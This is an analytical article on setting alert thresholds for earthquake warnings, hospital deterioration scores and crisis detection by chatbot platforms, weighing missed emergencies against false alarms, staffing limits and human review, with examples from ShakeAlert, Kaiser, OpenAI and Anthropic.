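On December 4, 2025, ShakeAlert issued a false warning of a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada. According to USGS, faulty communications between Reno and ShakeAlert's data centers produced false readings from three stations. A fourth station had a broken seismometer, and a fifth, in a city, picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were not sufficient. Robert de Groot, who leads ShakeAlert's operations team, told KQED that the system had alerted too many people before but had never delivered an entirely false alert.

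Only a minimum magnitude above 5.9 would have stopped this alert, and it would also have blocked warnings of many real earthquakes. A better safeguard is to require more evidence that an earthquake is happening, for example by waiting for additional stations to detect it, though this also takes time. In Japan on August 1, 2016, noise at a single seismometer produced a forecast of a magnitude 9.1 earthquake in Tokyo Bay. The forecast was meant only for specialist providers but reached people through phone apps, and the Japan Meteorological Agency cancelled it 15 seconds later, according to Metropolis Japan's *Japan 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026).

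Of the roughly 1,300 events that triggered alerts from Google's phone network in the period covered by Google's 2025 paper in *Science*, only three were not earthquakes, according to Ars Technica's *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system*. Two were thunderstorms, and the third was a mass notification from another system that made many phones vibrate at once.

The error rate of three in 1,300, or 0.2%, counts events rather than people. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports in its abstract that 85% of the people who gave feedback had felt shaking. For the other 15%, the alert was at best precautionary. Only 36% received the alert before the shaking, while 28% received it during the shaking and 23% afterwards. Under the chat service's rule that a flag must come in time to be useful, many of these alerts would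 count as misses.

In *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts*, Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026) examined a magnitude 6.2 earthquake near Istanbul in April 2025. The system detected it in 5.3 seconds and alerted over 16 million users, with 90% true positives and a precision of 99%. The median warning was 56 seconds for weak shaking, but people who experienced moderate to strong shaking had between a few seconds and 20 seconds, according to Stogaitis.

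### How many false alarms the public will accept

Surveys suggest that people are very tolerant of alerts even when they feel no shaking. Of the more than 1.5 million users who answered Google's questions after an alert, 85% rated it "very helpful", as did 79% of those who had felt no shaking. In the *Science* study, 84% of users said they would trust the system more next time, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Android earthquake early warning system proves effective on smartphones*.

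These figures probably overstate tolerance. People chose whether to answer, and those who had switched the alerts off in annoyance never saw the survey. In addition, nearly all the alerts were for real earthquakes, so someone who felt nothing could learn from the news that others nearby had been shaken, and be glad of the warning. People woken by an alarm for an earthquake that never happened may be less tolerant.

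Officials worry that false alerts erode trust. After one in Cuba in August 2026, Enrique Arango, the head of the national seismological service, warned that "when the alarm is real, no one will believe it" (Marquez, 2026, *Enrique Arango Warns After False Earthquake Alert*). The evidence from tornadoes is mixed, and the ShakeAlert team describes research on the negative effects of alerts as limited. Annemarie Baltay of the USGS is more hopeful, suggesting that an alert without shaking gives people practice in taking cover. This seems plausible if there are four false alerts a decade, but less so if there are four a week.

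The evidence therefore supports sending precautionary alerts for real earthquakes that may turn out to be weak. There is much less evidence on how many entirely false alerts people would put up with.

### Acting early and correcting later

When an action imposes little burden and is easy to reverse, a system should take it early on weak evidence, then update or cancel it as better evidence arrives. When the action imposes a heavy burden or is permanent, the system should usually wait, provided that help can still arrive in time.

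Whether to wait for more evidence depends on the cost ratio of a missed emergency to a false alarm. Suppose the chat service finds 100 conversations that each have a 10% chance of being an emergency, and 10 are real. If it waits ten minutes for more messages, it can rule out 60 of the 90 false alarms, but help will come too late in two of the real emergencies. Waiting is worthwhile if the cost ratio is below 30 to 1. The service should therefore wait before notifying a contact (19 to 1) or sending the police (4 to 1), but it should show the user a crisis line number (99 to 1) immediately.

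If waiting lost four lives that timely help would have saved, instead of two, the limit would fall to 15 to 1, and the service should notify the contact immediately. Operators therefore need to measure how quickly the evidence improves and how quickly the chance to help disappears. Earthquake scientists can estimate both from past recordings, but estimating them for a person in a suicidal crisis is much harder.

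How fully an early action can be reversed depends on how well its cancellation works. Japan's false magnitude 9.9 warning of October 16, 2026 was the first public earthquake warning the country had withdrawn. It cut power to part of the Tokaido Shinkansen, the bullet train line west of Tokyo, and stopped trains in both directions. Service resumed at 12:55 p.m., 15 minutes after the warning, so the railway could undo the action fairly easily.

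The correction went less smoothly for phone users. It took eight minutes, and some phones announced it with the same chime as the original warning, Metropolis Japan reports. A person who hears that chime may take cover again before reading that the danger is over. Docomo, a Japanese mobile network, failed to deliver the original warning to many of its customers, according to ケータイ Watch's *16日の緊急地震速報「M9.9」誤報の原因が明らかに、気象庁は緊急修正* (2026). That did no harm because there was no dangerous earthquake, but in a real one those customers would have received no alert from the network, however well the agency had set its threshold.

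A cancellation should have its own sound and wording and go to everyone who received the alert as soon as the evidence changes. Even then, if a chat service tells a friend that its notice was a mistake, the friend will still know that the user's conversation triggered it.

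## Matching alerts to the staff who respond: hospitals

Unlike an earthquake warning sent to phones, a hospital alert is useful only if someone has time to see the patient. When a ward gets more alerts than its staff can answer, some patients wait longer and staff may start to skim or ignore alerts. The threshold then affects both which patients staff are alerted to and how well they respond to each alert. The cost-based rule doesn't account for this because it treats each case as if no other patient were waiting.

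### Scoring a patient with NEWS2

NEWS2, which English hospitals must use, gives each of its six measurements 0 to 3 points depending on how far it is from normal, according to *Utilisation of the National Early Warning Score (NEWS)*. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets another 2 points. Here is the score for an invented patient.

| Measurement | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 22 | 2 |
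| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 108 | 1 |
| Pulse | 96 | 1 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 37.6°C | 0 |
| Total | | 5 |

Together these readings score 5, the threshold for an urgent review, though none is alarming alone. If a nurse then gives the patient oxygen and the saturation stays at 95%, the total rises to 7, the threshold for calling a critical care team.

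Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, took each patient's first NEWS2 score of the day at a Birmingham hospital and checked whether the patient died or entered intensive care in the next 24 hours. *Validation of NEWS2 as a triage tool for ambulance transport requests* tested NEWS2 on patients for whom health professionals had requested an ambulance.

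| Patients and outcome | Sensitivity at 5 | Precision at 5 | Sensitivity at 7 | Precision at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham: death or intensive care within 24 hours | 46% | 1.9% | 26% | 4.0% |
| Ambulance: death within 1 day | 62% | 1.4% | 39% | 1.9% |
| Ambulance: death within 30 days | 42% | 12.8% | 23% | 15.5% |

Precision in Birmingham was low partly because the outcome was rare, at 0.22% of patient-days. Pankhurst and colleagues excluded patients whose doctors had decided against attempting resuscitation, and those patients accounted for 88% of deaths outside intensive care. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports 16% precision at a threshold of 7 in Wigan, where researchers excluded only maternity patients and those on end-of-life care.

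Lowering the threshold from 7 to 5 in Birmingham would have caught 115 more of the 580 emergencies and added 9,854 false alarms, or about 86 for each extra emergency caught. Raising precision can mean missing many more cases. In *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older*, NEWS2 caught 71% of cases at a precision of 5%, but only 28% at 10%.

### How many staff each threshold needs

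Pankhurst and colleagues also estimated how many full-time clinicians the hospital would need if each response took an hour.

| NEWS2 threshold and rule | Alerts per 100 patients per day | Clinicians needed per 100 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 5, responding to every score | 37.6 | 7.8 |
| 5, responding once per patient per day | 12.3 | 2.6 |
| 7, responding to every score | 12.9 | 2.7 |
| 7, responding once per patient per day | 4.1 | 0.9 |

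The staffing numbers are rough because the one-hour figure comes from a single Dutch study of a rapid response team. But they are large enough to matter, because the clinicians who respond to alerts also do ward rounds and answer nurses' calls. More than half of the emergencies in Birmingham followed a first score below 5, and staff who spend their day answering alerts have less time to find those patients in other ways. Pankhurst and colleagues therefore opposed applying the threshold of 5 to every inpatient at their hospital.

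### Kaiser Permanente's workload threshold

Kaiser Permanente, a US health system, runs 21 hospitals in Northern California. Its Advance Alert Monitor uses vital signs, laboratory results and medical history to estimate each patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care in the next 12 hours.

*Incorporating an Early Detection System Into Routine Clinical Practice* (2016) describes how Kaiser prepared to use the system in two pilot hospitals. One working group was assigned to choose a threshold in light of the workload it would create. The hospitals chose a risk of 8%, at which staff would evaluate 10 to 12 patients for each one who deteriorated, which clinicians found acceptable. This threshold implies that missing a deterioration is 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm, although the hospitals chose it based on workload, not on a separate estimate of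 harms and benefits.

At this threshold the system produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. *Development and validation of an electronic medical record-based alert score* compared three scores at that alert rate. Kaiser's model caught 49% of deteriorations, compared with 44% for eCART and 40% for the original NEWS. Comparing detectors at the same workload shows how many emergencies the same staff could reach with each one. Kaiser's model had the advantage of being tested in the hospitals where its developers had built it.

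The 2016 account of the pilot gives the model's sensitivity as 25% instead of 49%. The lower figure may include only alerts in the 12 hours before a deterioration, since about half of the alerts came in that period.

The pilot hospitals showed the scores to ward staff but issued alerts only every six hours. Escobar, Turk and colleagues (2016), in *Piloting Electronic Medical Record–Based Early Detection of Inpatient Deterioration in Community Hospitals*, explain that they chose this interval to limit alert fatigue and because some data reached the system up to two hours late. The smaller hospital averaged two alerts a day and the larger one four. Even so, the 3,881 alerts concerned 1,413 patients, an average of nearly three alerts each.

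When Kaiser expanded the program to its other 19 hospitals, it removed the scores from ward staff's screens, according to *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done?*. Nurses working remotely now receive the raw alerts instead. They read the patient's chart, then contact a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and calls the doctor. The remote nurses also check afterwards that staff followed the protocol.

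The arrangement needs dedicated staff. *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports that Kaiser set aside the equivalent of 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses per hospital. If each works 40 hours a week, that is just enough to keep one on duty at all times. These nurses have three hours to act on an alert, and more than 90% of their responses meet the program's standards. A single hospital might struggle to pay for remote nurses as well, but Kaiser spreads their cost across 21 hospitals.

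Escobar (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, compared patients who reached the alert threshold after their hospital joined the program with patients who would have triggered an alert if the program had been running. In the first group, 15.8% died within 30 days, compared with 20.4% in the second. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (plausible range 10% to 22%).

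Mortality did not rise among patients who never reached the threshold, although the extra attention for flagged patients could have come at their expense. The study's main weakness is that Kaiser used practical considerations to decide the order in which most hospitals joined. Escobar also found no consistent change in treatment that would explain the fall in deaths, and could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture.

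### Whether alerts help patients

Randomized trials give stronger evidence. In the SCREEN trial, 45 wards in five hospitals switched on an electronic sepsis alert in random order, five wards at a time. Until a ward's turn came, the system recorded alerts without showing them to staff. Once switched on, the alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and the bedside nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it (*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*).

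In 2024, Yaseen Arabi and colleagues reported that patients on wards with visible alerts had a 15% lower risk of dying in the hospital within 90 days (plausible range 7% to 23%). Staff were also about twice as likely to order intravenous fluids within 12 hours of an alert when they could see it. Because wards switched to visible alerts at different times, the result depends on adjusting properly for other changes over those two years, when some of the wards were also treating COVID-19 patients.

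Nurses often check a patient more closely before the vital signs look alarming. The CONCERN score uses the timing and frequency of those checks to estimate risk every hour, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*. Staff see a green, yellow or red marker. Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues tested the score in two US health systems and published the results in 2025 as *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*. Across 60,893 hospital stays, the risk of death at any given time was 35.6% lower with the score, according to a summary by Liu. Stays were also more than half a day shorter, AMIA reports.

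Unplanned transfers to intensive care rose by about 25% in the CONCERN trial, possibly because staff recognized danger sooner and so moved patients sooner. Many evaluations count such a transfer as a bad outcome, and by that measure alone CONCERN would have looked harmful. But deaths fell, and by much more than in most studies of alerts, so hospitals should wait for other trials before expecting the same effect.

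Other results are weaker or null. Escobar describes a randomized trial by Marin Kollef and colleagues in which alerts to a rapid response team shortened hospital stays but did not change deaths or admissions to intensive care. In an earlier trial, *A trial of a real‐time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), notifying a nurse did not improve outcomes. Armando Bedoya and colleagues found no change in deaths or intensive care admissions with an automated version of NEWS, and frontline nurses largely ignored the score.

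*Digital innovation in healthcare* examined sepsis screening in English hospital groups, using data on 718,000 patients. The odds of death fell by 5% to 12% after screening began. But after adjustment for existing mortality trends, the fall was statistically significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced screening tools.

### The threshold and the response

Most of these studies compare alerts with no alerts at a single threshold. In Kaiser's study, both groups of patients had reached the 8% threshold, so the results can't show whether a threshold of 5% or 12% would have saved more lives. Finding that out would take a trial that assigned hospitals to different thresholds, as the defibrillator trial did with its devices.

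*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes an alert used at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's score reached 65 out of 100, the patient's nurse and physician received the alert, with instructions to meet and work through a checklist. The researchers compared patients who scored just above 65 with patients who scored just below it, who were similarly ill but had no alert. Those just above were about 10 percentage points less likely to need a rapid response call, go to intensive care or have a cardiac arrest, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 20 points.

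This is an estimate of the benefit for borderline patients. If patients at 65 gain that much, patients at 60 might gain too. But the meeting between nurse and physician could have replaced some rapid response calls without making patients better, so the figure may overstate the benefit.

Studies in which staff choose whom to help are harder to learn from. In *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, 2,906 ward admissions triggered an alert, and staff reassessed or treated 48% of these patients within 24 hours. Cardiac arrests occurred in 1.06% of that group and 2.07% of the rest. The threshold can't explain the difference because every patient had reached it, but the response may not explain all of it. Staff may have passed over some patients because they thought little could be done for them.

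### Evidence of alarm fatigue

People with alarm fatigue respond more slowly or less often because they have had too many alarms. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) measured it by filming nurses at a children's hospital. On an ordinary ward, 99% of the alarms about patients' vital signs required no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had received in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one.

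Some of that delay may be sensible, since a nurse who has just checked a child has less reason to hurry back. But repetition also seems to reduce responses to written alerts. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one during the same patient visit.

These studies are observational and do not establish the number of alerts at which fatigue begins. A nurse can probably handle more alerts if each takes seconds to check, or if most are right. Hospitals therefore have to measure how their own staff respond.

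### Fewer repeat alerts at the same threshold

A hospital can often reduce its alerts a great deal without raising the threshold. In Birmingham, responding once per patient per day would cut alerts at a threshold of 5 by two-thirds. That would leave slightly fewer alerts than responding to every alert at a threshold of 7.

The usual method is to mute repeat alerts for a fixed silent period. Mehta, Tweedy and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Prediction of Critical Deterioration in the PICU*, simulated this with past data from a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. With hourly scores and a 12-hour silent period, a 100-bed unit would have had about 10 alerts per 12-hour shift, and 80% of emergencies would have been preceded by an alert.

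At the same sensitivity, the unit's older warning tool flagged 1.6 times as many patients per emergency as the new model but produced more than three times as many alerts, because it repeatedly flagged the same children.

A silent period can also block the alert for a real emergency if the first alert was a false alarm, as it did in the simulation of the Epic Sepsis Model. One remedy is to send a new alert if the score rises sharply during the silent period. If a patient triggers an alert at 8% and a nurse finds nothing wrong, the system could stay quiet at 9% but alert again at 20%.

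Alerting on change helps with patients whose readings are always abnormal. Someone with chronic lung disease may breathe fast every day and trigger NEWS2 each time, although nothing has changed. The model developed in Wigan uses the trend over the previous 12 hours as well as the current readings. Its red alerts were correct 60% of the time, compared with 16% for NEWS2 at 7. Part of the improvement probably comes from a stricter threshold. A model score of 20 performed about as well as NEWS2 at 7, but the developers set the red alert at 80 and a less urgent amber alert at 50.

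Hospitals can also send each alert to one role. If an alert goes to a nurse, a charge nurse and a doctor, it interrupts three people, and each may assume that another will respond. Kaiser avoids this by using remote nurses. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied a simpler version in two ward areas of a British hospital, where the system reported abnormal vital signs straight to the rapid response team. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524, and the share of patients who died fell from 8.1% to 6.5%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the hospital may have contributed.

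### A team that can answer 20 alerts a day

In this invented example, a hospital has 700 patients and a response team that can answer 20 alerts a day, spending an hour on each. Its doctors judge a missed crisis to be 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, counting staff time as part of the harm, so the threshold that minimizes expected harm is a 5% risk. Assume that the risk score is calibrated and that the system alerts at most once per patient per day.

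| Score | Patients per day | Real deteriorations per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% or more | 20 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 5% to under 12% | 30 | 2.4 | 8% |
| All at 5% or more | 50 | 6.4 | 13% |

The capacity threshold, at which the number of alerts matches what the team can answer, is 12%. If the hospital set the threshold at 5% and the team answered alerts in the order they arrived, the team would reach only 20 of the 50 patients. On average, 2.6 of those 20 would really be deteriorating, fewer than the 4.0 the team would reach at 12%.

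But a threshold of 12% implies that missing a deteriorating patient is about 7 times as bad as a false alarm, and the doctors judged it 19 times as bad. By their judgment, the 30 patients a day who score between 5% and 12% should get a response. Seeing them would take another 30 hours a day, or about six full-time clinicians, and would reach almost 900 more deteriorating patients a year. The hospital's managers may decide that the money would do more good elsewhere, but they should record 12% as a staffing limit rather than the point at which patients start to need help.

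A quick first review could close much of the gap at a lower cost. Suppose a remote nurse spends 10 minutes on each of the 50 charts, or a little over eight hours a day, and rules out 30 patients, wrongly dismissing one real deterioration every two or three days. The team would still answer 20 alerts a day but would reach about six real deteriorations instead of four.

The hospital also needs some slack, because alerts don't arrive evenly. If they come at random and average 20 a day, the team will get more than 20 on about 44% of days. To keep that to 5% of days, the average would have to be about 14. The team needs less slack if some alerts can safely wait, as they can under Kaiser's three-hour limit.

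The threshold should still be 5% even if the team could answer 80 alerts a day. Having spare time doesn't justify responding to a patient at 2% risk, who probably doesn't need it and may lose sleep or worry as a result.

### Signs of overload

Slower responses are an early sign that a team has too many alerts. The hospital should track the time from each alert until someone assesses the patient, and look at the slowest tenth of responses as well as the median. Comparing busy shifts with quiet ones helps separate overload from other causes of delay. If staff take 20 minutes to respond on shifts with two alerts and 90 minutes on shifts with ten, the number of alerts is probably the problem.

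Staff may also dismiss alerts without reading them. Logs can show how long an alert stayed open and whether anyone looked at the patient's chart afterwards. Requiring staff to acknowledge alerts doesn't solve the problem, because they can click a button without taking in the message. A rising share of alerts with no recorded assessment is a better warning sign, provided staff have time to record what they do.

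Overload can also harm patients who never trigger an alert, so a hospital should track their outcomes too, as Kaiser did. The clearest danger sign is a slower response to the patients with the highest scores. It means lower-scoring alerts are delaying help for the people most likely to need it, and the hospital should add staff or raise the threshold without waiting for a full review.

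## Setting a threshold for each action: chatbots and online platforms

Hospital staff can examine a patient before deciding what to do, but a chat service usually knows only what the user has typed. It can show a helpline number, have a reviewer read the conversation, message a friend or parent, or call the police. A needless helpline banner is a brief annoyance, while a needless police visit can lead to a psychiatric hold or even a shooting. If the service used one threshold for all of these actions, it would either send police on weak evidence or withhold a helpline number from people who need it.

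The invented cost ratios used so far give each action its own threshold.

| Action | Cost ratio | Act if the probability of an emergency is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Show a helpline banner | 99 to 1 | 1% |
| Have a reviewer read the conversation | Depends on what follows | About 1% |
| Notify a contact the user has chosen | 19 to 1 | 5% |
| Send the police | 4 to 1 | 20%, or 30% if the user has a contact |

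The threshold for review needs its own calculation, because reading a conversation helps nobody unless it leads to something. Suppose that reviewers confirm 85% of the real emergencies they read and dismiss 95% of the other conversations. A correct notice to a friend does 19 units of good and a mistaken one does 1 unit of harm, as before. Reading a private conversation does 0.1 units of harm, counting the intrusion and the reviewer's time. At a probability p, a review is worthwhile if:

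0.85 × 19p > 0.05 × (1 − p) + 0.1

This is true when p is above about 0.9%. The service can ask for a review on much weaker evidence than it needs for a notice, because the reviewer will stop most false alarms before they reach anyone.

Sending the police has two thresholds because the service has to compare each action with the next milder one as well as with doing nothing. At a 25% chance of an emergency, sending the police does 2.5 units of good on balance, which is better than doing nothing, but messaging a friend does 4. Sending the police only becomes the better choice at 30%.

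### How platforms grade their responses

Facebook built the first large system of this kind. In 2017 it began using software to look for signs of suicidal thinking in posts, and by the end of that year had extended it to most countries outside the European Union. The software also used friends' comments, because a reply such as "Are you OK?" is a useful clue. Trained staff read the flagged posts and could offer the user support or contact emergency services. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. Facebook did not say how many of them had been in danger when help arrived, so outsiders could not calculate the system's precision.

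Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, offers a much milder response. *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a banner with helplines and a tool for making a safety plan, which a separate detection system displays when a conversation touches on suicide, self-harm or distress. If a user dismisses the banner, it doesn't reappear for about two hours, much like the silent period after a hospital alert. Anthropic would "rather offer support when it's not needed than miss an opportunity" to help. It says the detector also flags fictional scenarios about suicide. Flagging fiction is reasonable for a banner, which a novelist can close, but it would be a bad choice for a system that called the police.

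OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a longer series of steps for threats of violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and trained staff read it in context. The staff can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

OpenAI treats suicide and self-harm differently. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The policy rules out police referral however high the score. This limit is stricter than the cost calculation would set, but it also avoids police visits to people in a mental health crisis.

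For self-harm, OpenAI relies on people close to the user. Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's may receive a notice if the system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) reports that the company planned to add alerts about eating disorders. Adults can use Trusted Contact, which OpenAI launched in May 2026. It takes two actions, each requiring a different amount of evidence. When the automated system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. OpenAI notifies the contact only if human reviewers agree. OpenAI explains that the contact must have accepted an invitation beforehand and that either person can end the arrangement at any time.

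With this order, a user who was joking or writing a story learns about the flag before anyone else does, and a user in real danger may contact the friend sooner than a reviewer could. But someone who fears the notice may stop writing.

OpenAI describes these thresholds in words such as "serious safety concern", so nobody outside the company can tell what probability each one represents or compare it with the harm of a mistake.

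### The scale of the problem

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thinking or intent. The company warns that these estimates could change a lot as its methods improve, because small differences in measurement matter when cases are rare.

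It also acknowledges the trade-off between the two errors in a footnote: "To get useful recall, we have to tolerate some false positives." Recall is another name for sensitivity.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) reported that more than a billion people use ChatGPT each week. If the 2025 share still holds, about 1.5 million of them show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. Far fewer would meet the chat service's definition of an emergency, which requires a likely attempt within 24 hours. Calling the police about everyone with explicit signs would therefore send officers to a very large number of people in no immediate danger.

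Human review has a similar problem. If OpenAI used a detector as good as the chat service's and wrongly flagged 1% of its other users each week, it would flag about 10 million people by mistake. Reading their conversations, at ten minutes per person, would take more than 40,000 full-time reviewers. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes OpenAI's team as tiny and unable to keep up. A platform of this size needs either a much stricter threshold for human review than the harms of the two errors alone would suggest, or a better detector.

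OpenAI has tried to improve its detection of risks that build up over time. A request may look harmless until someone reads it alongside what the user wrote last week. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In the company's own tests on difficult cases that ran across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Extra context can reduce both missed crises and false alarms, but the company has to keep sensitive notes about some users, which it says it does only for a limited time.

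### What human review adds

The chat service's detector flags 10,890 conversations a week, made up of 900 real emergencies and 9,990 false alarms. Reviewers with a sensitivity of 85% confirm 765 of the emergencies and wrongly dismiss 135. Their specificity is 95%, so they also wrongly confirm about 500 of the false alarms.

| | Detector alone | Detector and reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 900 | 765 |
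| False alarms | 9,990 | 500 |
| Precision | 8% | 60% |
| Share of all 1,000 emergencies caught | 90% | 76.5% |
| Net benefit of notifying a contact | +374 | +739 |
| Net benefit of sending the police | −1,598 | +640 |

A reviewer's confirmation multiplies the odds of an emergency by 17 (0.85 divided by 0.05). Sending the police would do much more harm than good without this review, but does more good than harm with it, even though the two-step system catches fewer emergencies. If each review takes ten minutes, the service needs about 45 full-time reviewers, and more to finish every review within an hour at any time of day.

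Review helps most where the detector is unsure. The next table applies the same review to the three bands of scores used earlier.

| Score | True alarms after review | False alarms after review | Precision after review | Net benefit of notifying a contact | Net benefit of sending the police |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% or more | 382 | 22 | 95% | +381 | +377 |
| 5% to under 20% | 230 | 137 | 63% | +222 | +195 |
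| 1% to under 5% | 153 | 341 | 31% | +135 | +68 |

Review raises the net benefit of notifying contacts from −179 to +135 in the lowest band but reduces it from 427 to 381 in the highest. About half of the flags in the highest band are real emergencies, and reviewers wrongly dismiss 68 of them while sparing 418 people a mistaken notice. At a ratio of 19 to 1, the harm from those dismissals outweighs the benefit of avoiding the mistaken notices. The service would do better to notify contacts immediately at the highest scores and review the rest. Review is worthwhile in every band before contacting the police, because a mistake there does more harm.

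OpenAI reviews every notice to a contact. This review misses some emergencies and can delay a notice by an hour or more. It may still be the right choice, because fewer people might sign up if a machine could message their friends unchecked.

These results depend on how well reviewers judge *flagged* conversations. A wrongly flagged conversation is harder to dismiss than one about a recipe, so a reviewer who scores 95% on a random sample may do worse on flagged conversations. If the reviewers' specificity fell to 80%, they would confirm about 2,000 false alarms, and the net benefit of sending the police would fall from 640 to about 265. Below about 69%, police visits would do net harm again. Reviewers also disagree with one another. When OpenAI asked clinicians to judge whether chatbot replies in sensitive conversations were acceptable, the clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Although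 that task is different, the disagreement suggests that 95% is optimistic.

### Recognizing a crisis without acting on it

Even a correct flag does no good if the response is poor. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 AI models on 718 conversations that clinicians and crisis counselors wrote about suicide and self-harm. For each conversation, a clinician listed what a good reply should do, such as recognizing the danger, calming the situation or naming a suitable crisis service. A panel of three AI models then checked each reply against the list. The panel agreed with clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another.

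The models were better at recognizing a crisis than at directing the user to help. The median model met 82.5% of the criteria for recognizing the crisis and 70.3% of those for directing the user to help. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every recognition criterion, it missed at least one of the specified steps for getting help. The best model overall missed at least one step in 15.9% of such conversations.

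Most replies that missed a step still included some route to human help. In 18% of the incomplete cases, the final reply included none, and in 5.5% the whole conversation included none. A model that had recognized a crisis therefore gave no route to human help in its final reply about 6% of the time, and none anywhere in the conversation about 2% of the time.

These tests cover only the model's own words, so they would not count a banner that a separate system displays in the app. Their results are a good reason to add one. If the detector automatically displays a helpline number whenever the score reaches 1%, the user sees it even if the chatbot omits it. The chatbot's replies can then focus on calming the user down, where the median model met only 46% of the criteria.

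Transluce, an independent AI research organization, found a similar weakness in unclear cases when it simulated over 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of leading models. In its results, published in August 2026, newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and role-play about suicide, where detectors also have the most trouble telling a real crisis from an invented one.

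### Tumbler Ridge

The best-known miss by a chatbot company happened at the last step, after both the detector and the reviewers had noticed a problem. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and human reviewers examined it to decide whether it broke the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police because the reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", according to a letter to the Canadian government from Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy.

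In February 2026, the person behind the account killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered a second account, which its system for catching banned users had missed, and passed it to the police. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* that a later Mother Jones investigation found the attacker had discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for months.

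The automated system had already flagged the account in June 2025, so a lower threshold for flagging would have made no difference. Whether OpenAI called the police depended on a separate threshold, which it has since made more flexible on the grounds that a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police under the new criteria.

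The letter dates the work on these criteria to "several months ago", so the change may have begun before the attack. If it did, OpenAI could have reviewed accounts it had recently banned under the stricter rule. Any operator that lowers a threshold should do this, because some people who fell just short of the old threshold may still be in danger or dangerous to others.

The case also shows the weakness of having few options between a ban and a call to the police. A ban ends the conversation, but it doesn't bring anyone to help, and the company can no longer see what the person is planning unless it finds their next account. OpenAI has since added intermediate steps. Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and that OpenAI may pause accounts after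 several such chats. But neither step brings in another person who could check on the user.

The old threshold may have been too high, but one attack can't establish that, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many other accounts looked equally worrying and led to nothing. Suppose there were 2,000 such accounts, that one led to an attack with eight deaths, and that a police visit had an even chance of preventing it. Visiting all 2,000 people would save four lives on average, or one for every 500 visits. Many people would accept that if a visit meant a short conversation at the door, but fewer would if it often meant a search or an arrest. If there were 200,000 such accounts and still only one attack, it would take 50,000 visits to save one life.

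### Two hundred referrals

OpenAI reported more than 200 cases to the police or other authorities from July to September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is about 15 a week, or one for every 65 million weekly users. The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots. It did not say how many conversations it had reviewed, which countries the referrals went to, how many of the referrals led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

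The figure is therefore compatible with very good or very bad performance. If 120 of the 200 people were planning violence, the precision was 60%, and if only ten were, it was 5%. Neither number would show how many dangerous users OpenAI had failed to refer. The company has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of accounts it bans.

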